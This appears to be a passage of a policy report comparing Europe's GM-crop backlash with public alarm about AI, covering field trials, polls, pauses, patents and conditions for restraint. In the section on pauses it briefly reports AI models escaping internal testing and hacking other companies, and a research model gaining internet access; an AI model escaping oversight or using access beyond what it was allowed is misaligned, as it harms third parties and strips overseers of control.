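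Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, welcomed the vote as a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Morrison (2026) reports in *Could gene editing open the door to broader GMO acceptance in Europe?* that Bayer hopes successful edited crops will soften resistance to the older GM ones. Bayer sells GM seed, so its hope is weak evidence of how public opinion will change. The company also complains that European approvals remain slow and renewals cumbersome.

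Opponents object mainly to the loss of case-by-case risk assessment. Before the vote, Ohne Gentechnik, a German association for GM-free food, argued in *More field trials with plants from New Genetic Engineering in Europe* that the Commission's plans put the precautionary principle in doubt. Testbiotech also complains that the public in Britain can now find out hardly anything about field trials of edited plants.

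### New trials, and England's head start

Testbiotech is also the best source on the number of trials. It counted about 50 in the EU and Britain in August 2024, a figure that Ricroch and colleagues cite, and about 100 in Europe in March 2026. Most were trials of maize and potatoes. The total roughly doubled in 19 months, before the EU's new law applied. Some developers, like KWS, were probably preparing for it.

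These trials are still rare. The EU authorised about 60 between 2016 and December 2025, according to Testbiotech's *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025). That is about six a year, compared with 254 notifications for GM plants in 1998 alone.

Besides the EU's 60, the European total includes about 40 others, nearly all in Britain, which has less than a sixth of the EU's population. Britain had the same GM rules as the EU until Brexit. In March 2023 it passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, which in England exempts plants from GM rules if their genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Developers who want to run trials of these plants now notify the government instead of seeking GM consent.

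The contrast suggests that changing the law brings trials back fairly quickly, but the law is not the only difference. Britain kept strong public institutes for plant science throughout the GM dispute, and its government is paying for some of the work, including PROBITY, a three-year, £2.2 million project that tests edited crops on working farms. In 2027 five farmers will each grow a hectare of edited wheat beside a hectare of the ordinary variety, according to FarmingUK's *Gene-edited wheat moves onto farms as 20 growers sought for trials* (2026). Scientists at the John Innes Centre edited the wheat to produce longer and larger grains. The project will compensate the farmers because they can't yet sell the harvest as food.

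Products are taking longer to arrive than trials did. Parliament did not pass the detailed regulations until 2025. In 2026 a barley from Rothamsted Research became the first crop to receive a marketing notice, which confirms that it qualifies under the Act. Scientists used CRISPR to slow the breakdown of oils in its leaves and stems, so that cattle and sheep might get more energy from the same amount of feed. At the end of 2026, farmers and researchers were still evaluating it, according to Seed World's *Gene-Edited Barley First to Receive UK Precision-Bred Crop Marketing Notice* (2026).

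### Vandalism in Italy

Italy's political parties voted unanimously in June 2023 to allow field trials of gene-edited plants. On 13 May 2024 the University of Milan opened a trial of rice that its scientists had edited to resist a fungal disease, so that farmers could use less fungicide. It was Italy's first trial of its kind in more than two decades, according to Farmers Weekly's *Scientists lament attack on Italian gene edited trial crop*. Intruders destroyed it on the night before 21 June. The University of Milan (2024) called them "ecoterrorists" in a statement.

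Reports differ on the size of the trial. Farmers Weekly puts it at 200 plants, while Seed World's *Silver Linings Amid Vandalism* (2024), which draws on an interview with the lead scientist, Vittoria Brambilla, says she saved about 100 of 400 plants.

Eight months later, on the night of 12 to 13 February 2025, vandals uprooted gene-edited Chardonnay vines at the University of Verona's experimental vineyard in Valpolicella, according to the university's publication, Univrmagazine. The magazine describes the trial as Europe's first outdoor planting of edited vines. Decanter reports that the trial consisted of five plants, which scientists had edited to resist downy mildew. The university did not know who was responsible for the attack.

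A handful of people can destroy a trial even when most of the public is calm. In Italy, the attacks came after politicians had changed their minds and when few Europeans chose gene editing as a food concern. The attacks did not stop Italian research, but such small trials are easy to destroy, and a public university has to find the money to guard or replace them.

### A faster recovery: stem cells in the United States

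American research on human embryonic stem cells recovered from a political restriction within a few years. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, because creating new lines required destroying embryos. States, charities and companies could still pay for research on newer lines.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how the decision affected research. They took a core set of stem-cell papers from before the decision and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. Like Galasso and Luo in their study of radiation scanners, they used difference-in-differences. Their comparison group was early papers on RNA interference, another exciting new field, which the policy did not affect.

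American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007, although the restriction stayed in place until 2009. Scientists at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, while less prestigious universities recovered less well. Work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work. From interviews with scientists, Furman and colleagues concluded that the elite universities had found other funding and that foreign collaboration gave Americans access to places with looser rules.

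Furman and colleagues expected scientists to find ways around a restriction when the field is exciting, other funding is available and most researchers disagree with the policy. All three conditions held for stem cell research. European plant scientists could also look for other funders, but no donor could authorize a field trial or persuade a supermarket to stock the crop.

The study also counts scientific papers, which a laboratory can publish without selling anything. The closest European equivalent is therefore the output of plant scientists, which held up much better than field trials did. Stem-cell research shows that basic science can recover while a restriction is still in force, but it is weak evidence of how soon companies will return to a market that once rejected their products.

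## Has alarm about AI slowed AI research so far?

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and has stayed high. Yet AI research has kept growing. Private investment in American AI companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, and by one basic measure, OpenAI's models have been improving faster since early 2026. Governments and companies have held back some models and paused some training, but only for weeks. If alarm had reduced AI research as much as it reduced European field trials of GM crops, the fall would probably be visible by now, though a smaller effect would be hard to see during a boom.

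### Public concern

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports six years of polling on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the December poll, so the rise from 38% to 52% came in the eight months when many people were trying a chatbot for the first time.

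Although the overall average stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, after a dip to 39% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of all Americans who think AI does more harm than good also fell and then rose, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and back up to 39%.

Much of this worry is about work. In Pew's 2026 poll, 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Fear that AI could end humanity has become more partisan. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

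In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) that Coxon's resignation had propelled AI risk "into the public eye".

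It is less clear that the resignation changed many minds. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly in February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in late September. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, which would make concern appear lower in September than in February.

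Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better guide, because Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, barely changed from March. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found concern growing that same month. The surge may have raised fear of catastrophe without changing how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

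Most Americans would accept slower research. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. And 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

### Bills, lawsuits and pauses

Several of the best-known attempts to stop frontier AI in 2026 are still proposals. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI, as Reason reported in November, but it has not become law. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. A lawsuit can frighten investors before a judge rules, but this one is too recent for any effect to appear in research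 figures.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each laboratory adopt common limits on how capable its models may become, and cross a limit only once it can understand and monitor them well enough. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some company leaders have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear of helping China. In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described AI companies as "full speed ahead" even while they pleaded for rules or a global pause.

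A few measures did stop something. The table lists the main ones at the frontier in 2026.

| Start or announcement | Who acted | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| June | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release of GPT-5.6 | Until 9 July |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of the development of its Astra model | Under six weeks |
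| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a late stage of training | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

The first two measures restricted products, much as the EU's moratorium restricted the sale of GM crops but not research on them. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, according to the legal site Lawfare. The government lifted its restrictions on one of the models, Fable 5, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Center for AI Safety, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). Neither company had much time to lose customers, but both learned that Washington could delay a launch.

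OpenAI's pauses interrupted research, but only briefly. Eleven days is about 3% of a year. The company had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, less than six weeks after announcing that it had paused parts of Astra's development.

Public alarm was not the immediate reason for these pauses. OpenAI stopped parts of the Astra work after its own tests showed significant progress in cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. That pause began less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation, so public attention may have made the decision easier, but the August pauses came before the resignation.

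Dangerous incidents can also cause both alarm and pauses. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from the two companies escaped internal testing and hacked other companies in July. Such an event worries the public, but it also gives a company good reason to stop and check its systems even if nobody outside hears of it.

*The AI slowdown is coming*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described the closest thing to a chilling effect so far. It argued that companies were already holding back models, though no rule required them to, because they did not want to be blamed for a catastrophe. In its examples, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6-Cyber, companies were again deciding who could use a finished model. The article also argued that a wider slowdown was more likely than not.

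The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, began to apply in stages in 2025. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The EU thus gave developers more time while concern about AI was high, whereas European governments had responded to alarm about GM crops by tightening the law.

### Refusals of data centres

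Local opposition to data centres has stopped far more than any national law. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed from late March to June 2025. These figures end a year before the nationwide protests of July 2026, and data centres later became an issue in major election races.

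Frontier research needs so much computing that a shortage of data center sites could slow it. But the dollar totals do not measure lost research. They include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and a developer that loses one site may build at another. Much of the capacity also serves users of existing models.

The objections are also often local. Residents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and they might object to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. YouGov (2026) found many Americans uncomfortable with having a data centre nearby. A town council can block a data centre by refusing a building permit, and it may do so without ever discussing the risks of AI, but alarm about AI could lead more people to object.

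### Investment and pretraining

Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment in American AI companies at $47 billion in 2022, $67 billion in 2023 and $109 billion in 2024. Public concern rose most steeply in 2023, when investment grew by about 40%, and investment grew even faster in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on AI still helped lift American economic growth, according to Axios. Investment is a loose measure of research, since the money also pays for sales staff and for chips that run finished products.

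A more direct measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Developers test a model on text it has not seen and calculate its loss:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives the correct next piece of code a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 at that point, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly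 seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity, the same measure without the logarithm, fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

OpenAI released these figures because it was concerned about risk. Pachocki wrote that releasing them would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify doing so.

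The acceleration may be partly due to OpenAI catching up after earlier failures. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If some of the acceleration was delayed progress, the case for a lasting change of speed is weaker. This explanation is technical, so it would not suggest that alarm caused the slow stretch before 2026.

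Other measures give a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But two broader capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR offered a hypothesis to explain the gap, that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

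*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cautions that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Loss also measures results rather than effort, so a laboratory could in principle spend less on research and still progress faster, for instance because AI now does some of the work.

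None of these measures suggests that frontier research has shrunk. But they are weak evidence about the effect of the September 2026 surge, because the acceleration began seven months before it and a frontier model takes months to train. The rise in concern in 2023 is a better test. Three years after that rise, OpenAI's models were improving faster than before, whereas EU field-trial notifications had fallen by 76% three years after their 1998 peak.

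### European patents and the AI Act

The most detailed study of whether rules have slowed AI research is Tomić and Dragičević's *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026), from the London School of Economics. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to examine three sets of EU rules, including the AI Act. For AI, they selected about 102,000 patents on neural networks, machine learning and knowledge systems. They compared the number of applications in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the Act, with the yearly average for 2016 to 2020.

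| Measure | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in core-AI patent applications | 98% | 79% |
| Growth in core-AI patents with applicants or inventors in several countries | 127% | 105% |
| Growth in research spending as a share of GDP, 2018–20 to 2021–23 | 4.4% | 10.5% |

The second row is a check on quality, since companies seldom seek international patents for trivial ideas. The EU led the United States on both patent measures, though the rest of the world grew slightly faster than the EU, at 102%. The United States led on the third row, which covers research of every kind. Tomić and Dragičević reply that the gap in research spending had been widening gradually since 2005 and did not widen faster when the EU introduced new rules.

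They found no clear effect in either direction in a stricter test. They built a "synthetic EU" from American, British, South Korean and Swiss figures, weighted so that its AI patents followed the same path as the EU's before 2021. After that, the real EU did better than the synthetic one by 3.8 percentage points. But similar gaps were common when they ran the same test on 11 countries without the EU's rules, and the EU result was far from statistically significant (p = 0.58).

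Tomić and Dragičević also looked for a brain drain by comparing where inventors live with where the patent's applicant is based. They found more AI patents with American inventors and European applicants than the reverse, by 22 to 47 a year between 2018 and 2022, and interpreted this as a net flow of talent to the EU. This is doubtful because the inventors lived in the United States. By the same measure, BASF's move to North Carolina would have looked like a gain for Germany. The gap also shrank, as patents with European inventors and American applicants rose from 34 to 77 a year, while those with American inventors and European applicants rose only from 81 to 98.

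The larger weakness is that the AI comparison includes only one year after the "shock", 2021. Many of that year's patents must have rested on work that began before the Commission had proposed anything, and the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024. The data also end before ChatGPT and the jump in public concern. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't make stronger claims with only one later year.

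The study also could not separate the effects of regulation from those of subsidies, because the EU was subsidising chips and digital research while it prepared the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation, the only set of rules without matching subsidies, had a weaker record. Privacy patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States, although the EU led among international patents.

This evidence all concerns regulation, but alarm can also affect research without it, as it did with GM crops through British supermarkets. A study of patents and laws would miss an investor who backed away from AI because customers disliked it. Tomić and Dragičević do show that European AI patenting was growing quickly when the EU began to write its rules, which is a modest but useful correction to the claim that merely announcing rules drives research away.

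### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The clearest example of a sudden restriction comes from Italy. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority objected to the legal basis for collecting the data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI restored service on 28 April after making changes.

Economists used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment, much as Galasso and Luo had used the hospital scandal in Los Angeles. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while Italians turned to tools for bypassing the block. In a later study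 of over 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that inexperienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9% lower than less exposed ones. Investors evidently thought losing the tool would hurt the more exposed companies.

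These studies measure the use of AI, not research on it. OpenAI did its research in California, and a four-week ban in Italy could hardly have changed that work. Italians also found substitutes quickly, which suggests that national bans on software are easier to evade than bans on planting maize.

### Why a boom can hide a smaller effect

The three records side by side show no year in which a rise in concern went with a visible fall in research.

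| Year | Americans more concerned than excited | Restrictions | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | – | $47 billion of private US investment |
| 2023 | 52% | Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks | $67 billion |
| 2024 | 51% | EU adopts the AI Act | $109 billion |
| 2025 | 50% | First parts of the AI Act apply | OpenAI's loss still falling slowly |
| 2026 | 52% | Short delays and pauses; EU postpones some duties | OpenAI's loss falling seven times faster |

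The table cannot prove that alarm had no effect, because progress in AI causes both alarm and investment. People worried more about AI after seeing what ChatGPT could do, and the same success attracted investors. Concern and investment would therefore rise together even if concern kept investment lower than it would otherwise have been.

The study by Tomić and Dragičević has the same problem. They found that European AI patents rose along with the cumulative number of EU policy documents on AI, and concluded that companies were responding to this signal of official commitment. But officials may equally have written more about AI because companies were inventing more of it.

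Alarm could slow AI research substantially even while spending on it grows quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending would double every year without alarm, going from 100 to 800 in three years. If alarm cut the growth to 80% a year, spending would reach only 583. That is still almost six times the starting amount, but more than a quarter less than it would have been without alarm.

To measure such a loss, researchers would need a burst of concern unrelated to progress in AI. Coxon's resignation comes fairly close, since it had a precise date and an unusually large audience. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of the resignation, and a congressional election followed in November. Researchers could still compare projects that worry the public, such as general-purpose agents, with less controversial ones, such as weather forecasting, before and after September 2026. If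 spending on the first group slowed while spending on the second kept growing, alarm would be a likely explanation.

### People and money that alarm brought in

Concern about AI has also led to more AI research. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did so first. That December they and others founded OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Both companies now train some of the world's most capable models. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised $1 billion within months.

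People who leave an AI laboratory in protest do not always leave the field. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. But Jan Leike, whose warning about OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, left that company and joined Anthropic, another frontier AI developer, in the same month.

Some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of AI to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established companies, according to Axios. An AI company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which could attract investors, whereas a seed company could hardly have attracted them by warning that its maize might threaten humanity.

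The same concern has also led to research on safety. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, part of which funded 37 research teams. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to what became its AI Safety Institute. This research can also make AI more useful. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

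Most of these founders and donors acted on their own worries or those of experts, well before polls showed widespread concern. The British institute is better evidence about public alarm, because the government set it up amid the public attention that followed ChatGPT, though ministers may still have listened more to scientists than to voters.

Ordinary AI researchers seemed less worried than either group. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers who had recently published papers, conducted in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll. Only 3% named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use. Few of the people invited responded, and researchers who had given up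 AI out of fear may have been less likely to answer. Still, the survey gives no sign that alarm had turned AI researchers against their own work by 2024. It is too early to know whether the sharper concern among adults under 30 will reduce the number who want to join the field.

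## Under what conditions would AI go the way of GM crops?

Alarm stopped GM crops in Europe because developers needed permission and a worried minority of governments could withhold it. The American companies that train most of the leading AI models need no such permission. Their customers would miss the product, and rivalry with China gives the US government a reason to keep development going. AI is therefore much better protected than GM crops were in these respects, but it is more vulnerable in two others. Some of its own developers warn of catastrophe, and worry is greater in the United States than in continental Europe. Alarm could therefore lead to restrictions in the country that does most of the research, which never happened with GM crops.

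### Harrison's case that protest can work

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in the 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that technologies with very many uses always spread in the end, and that slowing AI isn't a real option. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that a society can hold a technology back for years, even if it spreads eventually. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, also thought electricity and the printing press were the wrong comparisons for AI, because individual tinkerers developed them, whereas a few very large companies are building frontier AI amid competition between the United States and China.

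He looked instead for technologies with similar forces behind them. He asked who was developing each one, what profit and strategic value it had, and what the public would give up by restraining it. He also compared the reasons for restraint, such as fear of a catastrophe or a disaster that had already shown the danger. His cases were geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

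For most of them Harrison estimated how far protest had changed the odds:

influence = chance of the restriction with protests − chance without them

He estimated that the protests raised the chance of Europe's moratorium on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. For example, if the moratorium had an 80% chance with the protests, it would have had a 30% to 50% chance without them. His estimate was 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs.

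These figures are Harrison's judgements, and he spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, though far longer on GM crops. His original formula assumed that if a restriction followed protests, the protests had made it certain. He changed the formula after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. His choice of cases is a bigger problem. He picked episodes in which somebody did restrain a technology, so they show that protest can work but not how often it fails.

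Harrison also wrote the 2023 essay that used the GM protests to ask whether activists could bring about an American pause in AI. He thought that public worry gave them a chance, and that the AI industry was probably lobbying no harder than the biotechnology industry had. He saw the main obstacle as political, because GM campaigners had sympathetic politicians in power and AI campaigners did not, though much has changed since 2023.

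AI companies are far richer than when Harrison wrote. OpenAI's value has risen from the roughly $30 billion Harrison cited to $500 billion in the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic's from about $5 billion to $183 billion. Harrison's comparison of lobbying was also doubtful from the start. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $25 million a year. Mikhail Samin, a critic who replied to Harrison online, cited $957 million of American technology lobbying in 2023 alone. Only part of that concerned AI, but even a tenth of it would be almost four times the biotechnology industry's yearly spending, before allowing for inflation.

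The campaigners have also gained allies among legislators. The Sanders and Casar bill to outlaw superintelligent AI has a sponsor in each house of Congress. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills in the states, of which 150 have become law. In July 2026 Illinois became the only state to require independent audits of AI laboratories' safety practices.

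The federal executive has been much less sympathetic. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that the winners in AI would be those who built, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts. A month later the government's standards institute told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, and a pause bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The obstacle Harrison thought most important is therefore smaller than it was in 2023, but it remains.

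### Is AI too valuable to restrain?

Samin objected mainly that GM crops and nuclear power are misleading comparisons for AI. Samin thought none of Harrison's cases involved companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers considered uniquely important for competing with other countries. In Samin's view, AI was more like the railways. To make politicians treat AI like CFCs, campaigners would need a clear scientific consensus on the danger, and loud protests with weak arguments could do harm.

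Harrison answered that large profits had not always stopped countries from abandoning a technology. A 2010 German law that extended the life of nuclear power stations offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, but Germany later closed them all. He added that Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 1968, even though some Swedish politicians had thought such weapons uniquely important for national security. He accepted that AI might matter more strategically than any of his examples.

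The German case is good evidence that a government will give up a profitable technology, although it took the Fukushima disaster of 2011 to change the government's mind. The Swedish case is weaker because, by Harrison's own account, Swedish leaders no longer valued the weapon highly when they gave it up. They had come to think that a small arsenal would deter few enemies, might draw the country into a war and would cost too much. For AI, the question is whether a government would give up something that it still thinks will decide its rivalry with another power. The GM dispute offers no evidence on that. The United States resented Europe's moratorium because it cost American farmers sales, but no government thought that its security depended on herbicide-resistant soya.

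Another reader, Michael Dello, objected that countries had used nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and GM crops before restricting them, whereas with very powerful AI it might be too late to impose restrictions after use had begun. GM crops in Europe are a poor example of this pattern, because the halt came before more than a handful of European farmers had planted any. Europe refused the technology early, which is what campaigners for an AI pause want society to do with AI.

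### Ten conditions side by side

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer compared how governments came to regulate AI, GM organisms, aviation, disinformation and self-checkouts. They found that distrust and politicised regulation tend to go together, and that distrust probably helped to politicise AI in the EU. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that alarm can turn either AI or GM organisms into a political issue. The table compares the conditions that affect what happens next.

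| Condition | GM crops in Europe | AI in late 2026 | Effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits users can see | Almost none for shoppers | Many people use AI and value it | Protects it |
| Easy substitutes | Ordinary soya and maize | Older or weaker models | Protects it somewhat |
| Permission or an exposed site | Official consent for every field trial | No consent for training in the US, but local permits for data centres | Mostly protects it |
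| Who holds a veto | Governments with 26 of 87 votes | No regular veto in the US, though officials have held back models | Mostly protects it |
| Powerful buyers | A few supermarket chains | Scattered users, but a few large investors | Protects it while investors stay |
| Ease of moving elsewhere | Easy for large companies | Easy from one American state to another, hard from the US | Depends on who restricts it |
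| Rivalry between states | A trade dispute | Competition between the US and China | Protects it |
| Allies in government | Five governments ready to block approvals | Some in Congress and the states, but not the president | Mixed |
| Capital | About $136 million per trait | $109 billion of private US investment in 2024 | Protects it while the money lasts |
| Warnings from experts and developers | Rare, especially from companies | Frequent, including from company leaders | Exposes it |

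The conditions are not equally important, and one strong veto can outweigh several favourable ones, so counting the rows would be a poor way to predict what will happen. Spain's government, for example, was friendly to GM crops but could not keep most of the country's GM trials while the rest of the European market stayed closed.

### What users would lose

Visible benefits might have helped GM crops less than their developers hoped. *European Responses to Biotechnology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Eurobarometer poll in which two thirds of Europeans said they would not buy GM fruit even if it tasted better. People don't always shop as they tell pollsters they will, and British shoppers had bought GM tomato purée when it was cheap, but the poll suggests that better-tasting fruit would not have ended the dispute.

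AI starts from a stronger position than GM crops did because people already rely on it. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports on a nine-country survey in which people used AI, saw its benefits and wanted rules rather than bans. But many were undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% gave a neutral answer or none when asked about AI's merits. About half of Europeans had no settled view of GM food in 1996, and support fell sharply over the next three years. The two surveys asked different questions, but European opinion of AI may also still be easy to change.

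These benefits protect existing products better than they protect research. As Harrison points out, a ban on training new models would not take away the models people already use. Voters might therefore accept a pause in training much more readily than a ban on chatbots. The European moratorium likewise blocked new crops but still allowed imports of approved GM soya.

Supermarkets could easily replace GM soya, but a business that gave up AI altogether would have to pay people to do the work or accept poorer software. If it only had to do without next year's model, though, this year's would often be an adequate substitute.

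Substitutes can also change what producers want. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support a global agreement on CFCs, partly because it could profit from selling the replacements. Harrison sees no obvious replacement for frontier models, so AI companies have less reason to support phasing them out.

### Who can say no

Field trials of GM crops had to take place outdoors, and in France the authorities published their locations. The Sentience Institute, an American research non-profit, lists this need for fields, which became sites of controversy, as one way GM crops differ from other technologies. AI researchers work inside guarded buildings, and protesters could not stop a training run the way they could stop a field trial, by pulling up the plants.

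Data centres are easier for opponents to find. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, describes an American town whose board of aldermen effectively ended one project in October 2024 by voting to remove data centres from its list of permitted land uses. But a developer can build elsewhere, because a data centre in one state can train a model for users anywhere, whereas a crop meant for French farms needs testing in something like a French climate. Many objectors also want a say in how companies build data centres (*Is the AI Backlash Becoming a New Democratic Movement?*, Politics and Rights Review, 2026). A developer can sometimes meet that demand by paying for power or using less water.

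Data centres matter more when a national government takes an interest in them. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that governments find physical assets far easier to control than knowledge or software. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States already restricts their export. A government that wanted to stop the largest training runs could count and inspect these chips.

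Alarm also has less effect where several bodies must agree before anything stops. Suppose three bodies each have a 30% chance of opposing a technology and decide independently. The chance of a halt is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if any one of them can stop it, but about 3% (0.3³) if all three must agree. The gap is smaller in practice because politicians respond to many of the same voters. Still, this difference in rules helps explain why the same level of worry could halt approvals in the EU and leave American law unchanged. A GM crop stayed off the European market unless enough governments supported it, whereas an AI model can go on sale in the US unless somebody acts to stop it. A new federal law to do so would normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

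There are exceptions, such as when the Commerce Department alone made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a delay of that length would reduce the value of a crop's sales by only about 0.5%. But a frontier model becomes outdated faster. If it can lead the market for only a year, 19 days is about 5% of the time when it sells best. A halt as long as Europe's six-year moratorium would outlast several generations of models.

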